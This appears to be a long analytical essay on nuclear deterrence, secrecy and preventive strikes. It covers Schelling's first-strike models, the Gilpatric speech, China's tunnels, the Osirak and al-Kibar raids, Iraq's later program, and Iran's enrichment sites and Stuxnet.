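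Wohlstetter argued that American ignorance about the accuracy of Soviet missiles would not deter Soviet planners, who knew much more about it. He was answering some commentators who were reassured by how much about a nuclear war was unknown.

### Why vulnerable forces tempt both sides to shoot

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) looked at what happens when both sides have forces that might not survive a first strike. He imagined going downstairs with a gun at night and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

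Schelling put this into a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack h, and suffering one −h. Suppose each side thinks there is a probability P that the other will attack for no good reason, perhaps by mistake. Waiting is then the better choice as long as

P < 1 − h

If h is 0.5, a side will strike first only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 50 percent. If h is 0.9, it will strike first if it thinks the chance is above 10 percent, although both sides would still prefer peace.

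Contrary to his expectation, one side's fear does not make the other more likely to attack if both are calm, calculating players who know each other's P. Either the original danger is large enough to make someone attack or nobody does. Each side's fear does increase the other's when people are nervous or rely on imperfect warning systems. A side that fears a surprise attack will set its radar operators to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm and gives the other side more to fear.

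Making forces harder to destroy lowers h, so it takes much more suspicion to start a war. Schelling compared two sides with vulnerable forces to gunfighters in the Old West, where either man could kill the other and the quicker one lived. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first.

He therefore thought Americans should probably welcome Soviet missile submarines as well as their own, since a Soviet leader whose submarines were safe would have less reason to launch early. He also thought Americans should perhaps hope the US Navy failed to find ways to detect those submarines, even though it had to keep looking.

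He also showed that more missiles could be safer than fewer. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's missiles, and the defender needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively.

| Missiles the defender owns | Missiles needed to cut the survivors to 100 | Attackers per defending missile |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 3 |

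This qualifies Wohlstetter's pessimism about dispersal, because the force an attacker needs grows faster than the defender's force. But it assumes one warhead per missile. From the 1970s, missiles carried several warheads that could hit separate targets, so one attacking missile could threaten several silos.

Schelling saw that openness could reduce the fear of surprise attack, but also that inspectors who could track a country's weapons would learn where to strike them. Once missiles became accurate enough to destroy anything they were aimed at, the weapons' survival would depend on the enemy not knowing where they were.

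### American openness about numbers

The United States publicized its forces heavily. The most famous statement was a speech that Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, on October 21, 1961, while the Soviets were pressuring West Berlin. President Kennedy had approved the text. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts.

Gilpatric said the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers able to reach the Soviet Union, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds. He said the United States could still do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could threaten to do by striking first. He promised to make the force even harder to destroy through "hardening, concealment and mobility." The plans included faster deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and more capacity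 to build Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force would spread among underground silos.

He gave totals but no patrol routes. This fits Green and Long's argument about what states can safely reveal, since knowing the number of Polaris submarines would have helped the Soviets far less than knowing their positions. Minuteman missiles relied instead on concrete and the number of separate targets for protection, because construction crews couldn't hide hundreds of silos on the Great Plains.

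Gilpatric also left out some American doubts. Twelve days earlier, in *Letter from Gilpatric to President Kennedy, October 9* (1961), he had asked to prepare for more nuclear tests, partly because the government badly lacked data on how vulnerable its own missile sites were. The speech still wasn't a bluff, because in 1961 its claim rested mostly on bombers and submarines, and the Soviets had very few missiles to attack with.

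The speech had several audiences. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric connected it to Berlin and to talks with NATO allies. The speech also corrected a mistaken belief at home. Kennedy had taken office amid fears of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor, but Gilpatric told WGBH that within weeks officials had concluded that the gap favored the United States.

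Gilpatric was telling the Soviets that they couldn't disarm the United States, which by Schelling's reasoning should have calmed everyone. But he was also telling them that the Americans knew how weak the Soviet force was, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to worry about an American first strike. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed* quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Kremlin boasts.

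They had some reason to worry. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a September 1961 memorandum for General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, questioned whether a war plan built around responding to a Soviet attack suited the Berlin crisis.

### Soviet boasts and Soviet secrecy

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had done the opposite, exaggerating what his missiles could do while hiding how few he had. In 1957, after the first Soviet test of an intercontinental missile, he told an American reporter that his missiles "cannot be stopped" and proposed a rocket-shooting contest, according to Time's *Shooting Match*. He later said that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles "like sausages." According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he knew full well that he was behind and was deeply worried about it.

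Soviet secrecy made the boasts believable for a while. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency had expected in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 150 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Army and Navy had expected 50 and the Air Force 200. The real number was four, according to Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles*. U-2 spy planes had not photographed the whole country, and Air Force analysts argued that many missiles could be in the areas they had missed.

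That uncertainty gave Khrushchev some protection, since American planners could not be sure of finding every missile. But it also helped the Air Force argue for many more American missiles. His boasts were a poor way to discourage a first strike, because he was advertising the power to attack while his few large missiles stood on exposed launch pads, where they would have been easy to destroy. A rival who believed him had reason to fear a Soviet attack and plan to destroy the missiles before they could be launched.

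The protection disappeared when American intelligence improved. A September 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published in the State Department's collection of historical documents, reports the first positive identification of Soviet long-range missile sites. A month later, Gilpatric publicly exposed the bluff.

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, where they could reach the United States. According to the CIA, the Soviet General Staff at first confined the planning to five officers. In *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961* (2022), an excerpt from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg accepts some blame for "greasing the skids" toward the crisis that followed, because he had helped draft the speech. The timing is consistent with his account, but Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and he already knew about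 his missile shortage. It seems more likely that the speech took away his easiest remedy, bluffing, than that it created his problem.

In the longer term, the Soviets built a force like the one Gilpatric had described. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963) shows that American agencies expected hardened missiles, missiles that submarines could fire while submerged, and a large program of defenses against American missiles. By October 1972 the Soviets had an estimated 1,527 launchers for intercontinental missiles and 516 on submarines, according to a declassified study posted by The Black Vault. American openness had not persuaded them to give up and may have shown them what to copy, though a state that far behind would probably have built more missiles anyway.

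### China's tunnels

China said very little about its nuclear forces for decades. American officials had considered attacking its nuclear program before its first test in October 1964. After the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but it didn't say how many it had or where it kept them. Its force of perhaps a few dozen long-range missiles was too small to survive an attack by numbers alone, so China depended on attackers doubting that they could find every missile.

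In 2008 and 2009, Chinese media began to describe an "underground Great Wall" of tunnels, reportedly about 5,000 kilometers long, where the army's missile force could hide and move its weapons. The reports included no map and no count of missiles or warheads. They appeared only after soldiers had dug most of the tunnels, so a rival could not respond by attacking before the work was done.

In 2011 a team at Georgetown University led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, suggested that China's tunnels might hold as many as 3,000 warheads. Most other estimates were in the low hundreds, and critics replied that China had never made enough bomb fuel for that many. Congress soon ordered the military to report on whether American forces could "neutralize" the tunnels.

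The disclosure made a disarming strike look harder, but it also led some Americans to think that China had a much bigger arsenal and to look for ways to attack it. Khrushchev's boasting had caused the same reaction, whereas China caused it by publishing a plausible figure for the length of its tunnels without the figure that would have put it in proportion. There is little evidence that the tunnels prevented an attack, since no American government is known to have been planning one at the time.

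### The closing window

By revealing its tunnels late, China avoided showing adversaries that they had limited time to attack successfully before its resilience was complete.

In the invented example from the opening section, the rival gains 20 by striking before the owner disperses the program and loses 4 by striking afterward, so a rival that waits will not strike and will gain nothing. If it learns of the dispersal plan in advance, it can compare a gain of 20 now with a gain of 0 later.

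Even if a strike would gain the rival 20 today, the rival may have held off because waiting could make the attack unnecessary. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that talks will stop the program within a year. That would be worth 50 to the rival, which would get its five years of delay without having to strike. If talks fail, it can strike then and still gain 20. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29, so the rival does better by waiting than by striking now for 20.

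Now the owner announces that it will finish dispersing the program within the year. If talks fail, the rival will have missed its chance to strike, so waiting is worth only 0.3 × 50 = 15. Silence helps only if the rival isn't too suspicious. The table assumes that the rival will learn by the end of the year whether the owner has dispersed the program.

| What the rival believes | Value of waiting | Value of striking now | Choice |
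|---|---|---|---|
| The owner will not disperse | 29 | 20 | Wait |
| 50% chance of secret dispersal | 22 | 20 | Wait |
| 80% chance of secret dispersal | 17.8 | 20 | Strike |
| The owner has announced dispersal | 15 | 20 | Strike |

The rival switches at about 64 percent.

Fearon explains that the owner often can't placate its rival by promising to behave well once it is safe, because after the shift it will have no reason to keep the promise, and both sides know it. He calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause war even when the two sides agree completely about their relative strength. The declining side may fear only the worse terms it will have to accept in peacetime, as German leaders did in 1914 when they watched Russia's army grow. The rising state could avoid the problem by limiting its own strength, but a vulnerable program would then remain vulnerable.

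Robert Powell (2006) worked out how large the shift has to be. Let d be the fraction of the disputed prize that a war would destroy, and Δ the coming rise in the growing side's chance of winning. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half or more, no rise is enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points. In this model, a closing window is therefore most dangerous when an attack would lead to little destruction. That may be true of bombing one undefended plant, but it isn't true of attacking a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

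Powell also showed that the gunfighters have the same problem. A gunfighter who talks instead of shooting gives the other the chance to shoot first, which is a sudden shift in power.

This helps explain why Gilpatric could safely announce that American forces would become harder to destroy. The Soviets could not have disarmed the United States in 1961, so they had no period of vulnerability to exploit. Khrushchev's position in Cuba was much worse. American planes photographed the missile sites in October 1962, and Kennedy's advisers debated bombing them before the missiles were ready to fire.

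Khrushchev had tried to keep the missiles secret until they were in place. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that such secrecy makes preventive war possible. If a rival can see every military investment, the threat of attack deters a state from starting any that would greatly shift power, and peace holds. If investments can be hidden, a state may be tempted to present its rival with a fait accompli, and the rival may attack on weak evidence. The 80 percent row in the table shows this second case. But the peace under full visibility would not reassure an owner who wants to disperse, because it would depend on the owner never starting to do so.

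Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual account doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is fairly strong for a strike that sets the owner back five years, because the owner can rebuild and the rival will face the same choice again. That lowers the value of striking, unless the rival expects something else to change in those years.

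Leaders have also considered attacking during a window of opportunity, then let it close. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Americans might then have to ask whether they had a duty to start the war "at the most propitious moment," though Eisenhower never started one.

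### The 1972 treaty

By the early 1970s both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike, and both were building defenses against missiles. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited these defenses but left thousands of weapons in place. This approach follows from Schelling's argument. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) had recommended making each side's retaliatory weapons more secure, and treated the ability to hurt the other side's civilians as less provocative than the ability to destroy its missiles.

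Suppose two sides have 1,000 missiles each, and one side also has 100 perfect interceptors around its cities. If the other side fires all of its missiles first, 900 get through, so the shield is almost useless. But if the side with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of the other side's missiles, its interceptors can stop the remaining 100. Because the shield works only if its owner strikes first, the other side will want more missiles, and in a crisis it will want to launch them before it loses them.

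Unlike interceptors around cities, those around missile silos leave a rival able to destroy cities and take away only its hope of getting away with a first strike. They also don't need to be as reliable. Schelling pointed out that a defense with an even chance of saving Chicago would be discouraging, while one that saved a large fraction of the retaliatory force might be more than enough.

The treaty followed this distinction imperfectly. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to a single site. The Americans chose a missile field in North Dakota, which fit the theory. The Soviets kept the defenses around Moscow. Those defenses protected millions of people, but they also protected the leaders who would have to order retaliation, and getting that order given was one of Wohlstetter's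 six hurdles.

Many people found it repugnant to deliberately leave whole populations exposed to attack. Schelling had compared the arrangement to the old practice of exchanging hostages, and conceded that a country might not want to exchange so many. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defenses against smaller arsenals, such as the one it expected North Korea to have.

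In the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites when these were checking compliance, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. A companion agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers, had the same rules. Each country's analysts could therefore count the other's missile submarines in the shipyards, but neither country had to disclose where its submarines went after they left port.

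## Iraq's and Syria's reactors, each destroyed at a single site

Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were each building one large reactor at a fixed site, and Israel bombed both reactors before they started operating. Neither country had an equivalent of a missile submarine, which is hard to find and destroy. Iraq had declared its reactor and accepted inspections, while Syria had kept its reactor secret.

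### Osirak, a declared reactor near Baghdad

The Osirak reactor stood at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center southeast of Baghdad. According to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor that made plutonium much less efficiently. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, still called the purchase the first actual step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

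Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so IAEA inspectors would visit. Bennett Ramberg's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association, explains that French staff would also help manage the reactor through 1989 and that France could withhold new fuel if Iraq misused it. These arrangements were meant to reassure other countries, but they didn't make the reactor harder to destroy. Iraq had no second reactor of that size and couldn't build one without foreign help.

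Iran was the first to attack Iraq's reactor site at Tuwaitha, bombing it with two Phantom jets on September 30, 1980, eight days into the Iran-Iraq War. The CIA reported the next day that the jets had hit only secondary buildings. An Iranian pilot complained that the planes might as well have dropped "a sack of rocks," according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012). *Document Friday* also repeats an unsourced account that Iran photographed the reactor two months later and gave the pictures to Israel.

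Most of the French technicians left after Iran's raid, and Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the site was unsafe. Iraq protected the site with earth banks and camouflage nets and tried to buy blastproof doors. These measures were modest for a building whose location everyone knew. The failure of Iran's raid was also no reason to expect a better-planned one to fail.

### Why Israel struck before the reactor started

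Israel had already tried to persuade France to cancel the sale, leaked alarming stories to the press, and sabotaged the reactor core in a French warehouse in April 1979. Ramberg also attributes the killing of three scientists to Israel, but the project continued.

By the fall of 1980, Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to bomb Osirak before it began operating, so that the attack wouldn't release radioactive material. At a security cabinet meeting on October 14, Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, the military intelligence chief Yehoshua Saguy and others objected. They questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and whether a raid would succeed, and they expected serious political damage, but Begin prevailed.

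Israel had a deadline for bombing Iraq's reactor because an attack after it started running might have spread fallout near Baghdad. Iraq's resilience had little to do with the deadline, since a running reactor would have been just as easy to hit. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the wreck in December 1982, later disputed the fallout danger, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin's deadline depended on what he believed at the time.

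On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes and all returned safely. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), CIA analysts reported that the bombs had destroyed the containment vessel and the control room, but that many underground components had suffered little or no damage. They thought France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years, and Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay, but France eventually declined. Iraq had little use for the surviving pumps and heat exchangers without a supplier willing to replace the rest.

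### Al-Kibar, a secret reactor with no known duplicate

Syria avoided inspections by keeping its reactor secret. The reactor was at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. In April 2008 American intelligence officials said that North Korea had helped build it and that it resembled the plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Syria had disguised the building with extra walls and a false roof, and had avoided visible air defenses because they might have drawn attention to it.

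American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for. In 2007, photographs taken inside it showed that it was a reactor. Press accounts generally agree that Israeli agents copied the photographs from a Syrian official's computer, but differ on where and when. Syria had protected the reactor only by disguising it, so the photographs left it with no protection.

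Israel asked the United States to bomb Syria's reactor. President George W. Bush declined, partly because his intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on the night of September 5, 2007.

Syria first said that Israeli planes had dropped munitions on empty land. President Bashar al-Assad later said they had hit an unused military building. Workers cleared the wreckage and built a new structure there. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

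Syria had hidden the reactor, so it would have had to admit that it had a nuclear program before it could claim that the program would survive the loss. A loud campaign against Israel would also have made people ask what the bombs had hit. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Assad to avoid retaliating.

Nobody is known to have found a second Syrian reactor. The IAEA suspected that three other sites had links to al-Kibar, and in 2025 it reported finding uranium particles at one of them, but a supporting workshop could not have replaced the reactor. Ramberg concludes from al-Kibar that bombing can end the nuclear ambitions of a country that lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Iraq had more of that capacity than Syria did.

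### What Iraq built after 1981

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned. Jafar eventually ran the nuclear program. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said, according to Reiter. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise factories and to hide heat sources from reconnaissance. It also showed them how to build walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the frame standing, so that the building could be repaired quickly.

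The main new method was electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project. A magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the heavier ions follow a slightly wider curve. In Iraq's larger machines, where the curve had a radius of 1 meter, the two isotopes were only about 13 millimeters apart after half a circle. The process is slow and uses a lot of electricity, and foreign experts had largely dismissed it. But Iraq had cheap power and could buy the equipment without triggering export controls. To avoid suspicion, it ordered large iron parts from Europe in rough form and finished them at home.

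In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Jay Davis and David Kay (1992) describe what they and other UN inspectors later found. A plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was designed for 70 large separators that could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. A Yugoslav firm built it to Iraqi specifications. The Iraqis then used the same plans to build a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, in the north. They designed the bomb at Al Atheer and made components at other plants.

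The concealment worked well. In June 1983, CIA analysts saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. They had noticed Iraq paying more attention to secrecy, but thought its chances of making bomb material depended on a foreign supplier selling it a large reactor. They also suggested that Iraq might want a civilian power reactor partly because Israel would face stronger condemnation for bombing one.

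### What the 1991 air campaign missed

When an American-led coalition went to war in January 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, it bombed Tuwaitha heavily. Planners thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. Its importance became clear almost by accident, when an American plane that had been diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment.

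That reaction also exposed the duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat. Iraq had saved design work by reusing Tarmiya's plans there, but because the buildings were identical, once the Americans knew that Tarmiya mattered, they knew that Ash Sharqat did too. Large air raids destroyed both plants.

The redundancy was unfinished anyway. Only 8 of Tarmiya's 70 separators were running when the war began, and Iraq was still building Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya's declared output was about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent.

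Much of the rest survived because Iraq could move it or because the planners didn't know about it. At the height of the bombing, Iraqis took irradiated, highly enriched uranium out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits in farmland, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Davis and Kay write that inspectors found facilities that had been unknown, or at least not targeted, during the war.

The inspectors had advantages that pilots lacked. The ceasefire gave them the right to enter any site, and a defector described a huge electromagnetic project. In June 1991 Iraq kept them out of a military compound for three days, then let them in once it was empty. On June 28 they arrived without warning at another compound, near Fallujah. When guards stopped them at the gate, some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed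 the convoy while Iraqis fired at them.

Iraq declared its enrichment programs on July 7. An IAEA report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) shows that Iraq continued to deny the purpose of Al Atheer. Bombing had done a lot of damage, but only people on the ground could find out how much was left.

### Whether the 1981 raid delayed the bomb

Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the Osirak raid had delayed Iraq's program by as many as 15 years. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's the best-argued version of this claim. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish before the 1991 war.

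The argument depends heavily on how much plutonium Osirak could have made, and the estimates Reiter collected differ by a factor of 25. The last column assumes that a bomb needs 5 kilograms, the amount he gives for the most sophisticated design, and that nobody would have interfered.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
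| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The CIA thought that a blanket of uranium around the core could raise output to 10 kilograms a year, but that the inspectors or the French would probably notice it. Reiter doubts that Iraq could have diverted even one bomb's worth without being noticed. Iraq would have had to make about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, falsify the records and ask France for suspicious amounts of extra fuel. France could then have cut off the supply.

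Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was less confident in these safeguards. Iraq had already shut inspectors out after the Iranian raid, and it could have used wartime blackouts as an excuse to keep the cameras from recording. Reiter replies that foreign technicians would still have been there and that Iraq couldn't have hidden the demand for fuel. This is reasonable, but it assumes France would have confronted an important oil supplier. Reiter's best evidence for this is that France gave up the money it could have earned by rebuilding the reactor. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) reports that declassified American documents also suggest the European builders had secretly contained the danger.

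The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied the program using new Iraqi sources, including interviews with Jafar and other scientists. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. She found that before the raid, Iraq's pursuit of a weapons capability was "both directionless and disorganized." In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for experience it could use later if it acquired a better plutonium reactor free of inspections.

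So she accepts Tamsett's point that enrichment was a slower route, but agrees with Reiter that the raid made Iraq more determined. Her claim that no weapons program existed is harder to reconcile with Reiter's account, in which Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. But that story comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi physicist whose reliability several people have challenged. Captured records show Saddam telling aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons. He may well have wanted a bomb for years without organizing anyone to build it.

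The Iraqi scientists also had a motive to blame Israel. Jafar repeatedly told inspectors that Iraq had followed every rule at Osirak. To Davis and Kay, such conversations seemed to imply "we hadn't cheated yet," and they considered Iraq's real intentions for the reactor still unknown.

In *The Osirak fallacy*, Richard Betts goes further than Braut-Hegghammer, arguing that there is no evidence of any delay and that the raid may have sped up Iraq's nuclear program. There is strong evidence that Iraq put more effort into the program after the raid, but it is harder to show that this would have produced a bomb sooner, because nobody knows when Saddam would have started a secret program if Osirak had survived. Reiter concedes that successful inspections might eventually have pushed him into one, though probably later than the raid did. Statistical studies of many attacks can't settle that question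 for Iraq either.

Iraq had no bomb in 1991, but that alone doesn't prove that the raid worked. Its scientists still hadn't solved several design problems that a plutonium bomb would also have posed, such as making the explosive lenses that compress the core. They were getting closer, and the former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 better explains why that didn't happen than Israel's raid nine years earlier.

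### Resilience that Iraq kept secret

By 1990 Iraq had a dispersed program, a duplicate plant under construction and thousands of trained people who could rebuild. A rival that knew this might have concluded that another raid like the one on Osirak would achieve little. But Iraq had hidden its ability to recover, so that ability couldn't deter anyone. Secrecy instead protected the program by leading outsiders to believe there was little left to attack, which Braut-Hegghammer calls a false sense of security.

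Iraq had good reasons not to reveal its second plant. It would have had to admit that it had deceived the IAEA, and it would probably have lost the foreign suppliers who were selling it centrifuge technology. Because only 8 of 70 separators were running, it would also have shown its enemies that they had limited time to strike before the plant was fully operational.

Disclosure probably wouldn't have stopped the bombing in 1991 either. The coalition was already going to war over Kuwait, and once its aircraft were flying over Iraq, adding a nuclear site to the target list took little extra effort. An attacker in that position will strike even if it expects only a short delay to the program, or a small chance of one. Telling the coalition about Ash Sharqat would mostly have helped it choose targets sooner.

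After invading Kuwait, Iraq tried to build a bomb quickly. It planned to divert the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors had been checking and turn it into metal for a weapon by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, but the effort failed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* records that Jafar later told inspectors Iraq hadn't intended to test a bomb until it had accumulated a few. If Iraq had kept to that plan, it would have stayed silent until it could threaten nuclear retaliation.

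## Iran's nuclear program, known, buried and bombed

Iran is the hardest case for the view that visible resilience prevents attacks. Iraq had kept its resilience secret, but much of Iran's was public. For more than 15 years, foreign governments knew that Iran had a second enrichment plant inside a mountain, and knew roughly how deep it was and how many centrifuges it held. Israel and the United States still bombed the program in June 2025, and again in a war that began on February 28, 2026.

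### Two plants and years of inspection reports

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, south of Tehran. IAEA inspectors who visited in February 2003 found an unfinished enrichment plant with underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges. Concrete and several meters of earth would protect the halls from ordinary bombs, but perhaps not from bunker-busting bombs.

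Iran then built a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. It told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, apparently because it had learned that Western intelligence agencies had found the site. Four days later President Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed it publicly. Obama said the plant's size and layout didn't fit a peaceful program.

In a letter to the IAEA that October, Iran said that other countries had threatened to attack Natanz and that it wanted a spare plant so enrichment could continue if they did. North Korean officials never gave a reason like this for showing Hecker their centrifuges. But Iran gave its reason only after foreign agencies had found the plant, and building a spare plant in secret made the program look more dangerous as well as harder to destroy.

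Every few months the IAEA reported how many centrifuges Iran had installed at each plant, how many were running and how much uranium it had enriched to each level. Outside analysts quickly turned these figures into estimates of what Iran could build. Two days after the agency's report of November 19, 2024, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) concluded in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that Iran could make more weapon-grade uranium than it could have in August.

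Outsiders knew less about Iran's spare equipment. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had been unable since February 2021 to visit the workshops that make and test centrifuges, so they couldn't say how many centrifuges the country had.

Iranian leaders also said that no attack could destroy what their engineers knew. In February 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian said that if enemies hit a hundred nuclear sites, Iran would build a thousand more, because enemies could strike buildings but not the people who built them. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said much the same after the June bombing. Any government could make this claim, but Iran had some evidence for it, having spent decades training centrifuge engineers. Israel seems to have taken the claim seriously, since it killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025.

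### What Stuxnet did to the centrifuges

The first major attack on Natanz used a computer worm, Stuxnet, against which the plant's concrete offered no protection. The United States and Israel reportedly developed it together, though neither has officially admitted doing so. Stuxnet spread between Windows computers until it reached the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges. One version raised the frequency of the motors' power supply from the normal 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for 15 minutes, and weeks later slowed the motors almost to a stop, while hiding the changes from the operators.

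Because inspectors were counting the machines, outsiders could measure the damage.

| Date of the IAEA's count | Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | 4,920 |
| January 2010 | 3,772 |
| February 2011 | 5,184 |

Albright's Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, based on how many Iran removed and replaced. Ordinary breakdowns may explain some of these losses, since Iran's early centrifuges often failed. Stuxnet slowed the plant's growth, but production of enriched uranium kept rising throughout because the remaining centrifuges worked better than before.

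Iran's responses to two later acts of sabotage made the program harder to attack and brought it closer to a bomb. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, and Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. In April 2021 saboteurs cut the power at Natanz. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and much closer to the 90 percent usual in bombs.

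### Barak's "zone of immunity"

In November 2011 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, told CNN that Iran was entering "a zone of immunity." The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb* quotes him as saying that Iran was making its program more redundant and spreading it over more sites, with more hidden parts. He thought that in about nine months nobody would be able to do anything practical about it. He was especially worried about Fordow, which was nearly 100 meters under a mountain, and had said that no conventional strike could destroy it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Barak*.

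Iran would reach the zone of immunity partly by accumulating know-how, raw materials and experience, according to a definition by the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, who interviewed Barak for a *New York Times Magazine* article in January 2012. Foreign Policy's *What's new in the latest speculation over Israel attacking Iran* (2012) quotes the definition.

The closing window Barak described was real, like the one in the earlier calculation, but it closed sooner for Israel than for the United States. Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow's centrifuge halls, while the United States was working on one. If Israel waited, it would have to trust the Americans to act later.

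Barak and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to strike first. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) covers taped interviews in which Barak said plans to attack fell through three times between 2010 and 2012. By his account, the military chief said in 2010 that his forces weren't ready, two ministers hesitated in 2011, and the 2012 timing clashed with a joint exercise with the United States. According to the Israeli analyst Shemuel Meir, Barak hoped only to damage some critical facilities, so even he was arguing for delaying Iran's program, not ending it.

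In 2012 Iran turned 38 percent of its most highly enriched uranium into fuel for a research reactor. Barak said this allowed Israel to wait another eight to ten months before deciding whether to attack. An opinion piece in The Jewish Press objected that Iran was still fortifying and dispersing its plants, so Israel was losing its chance to attack as fast as before. The objection is right on Barak's own terms, because if he thought Israel would soon lose that chance, it shouldn't have mattered much that Iran was now further from a bomb.

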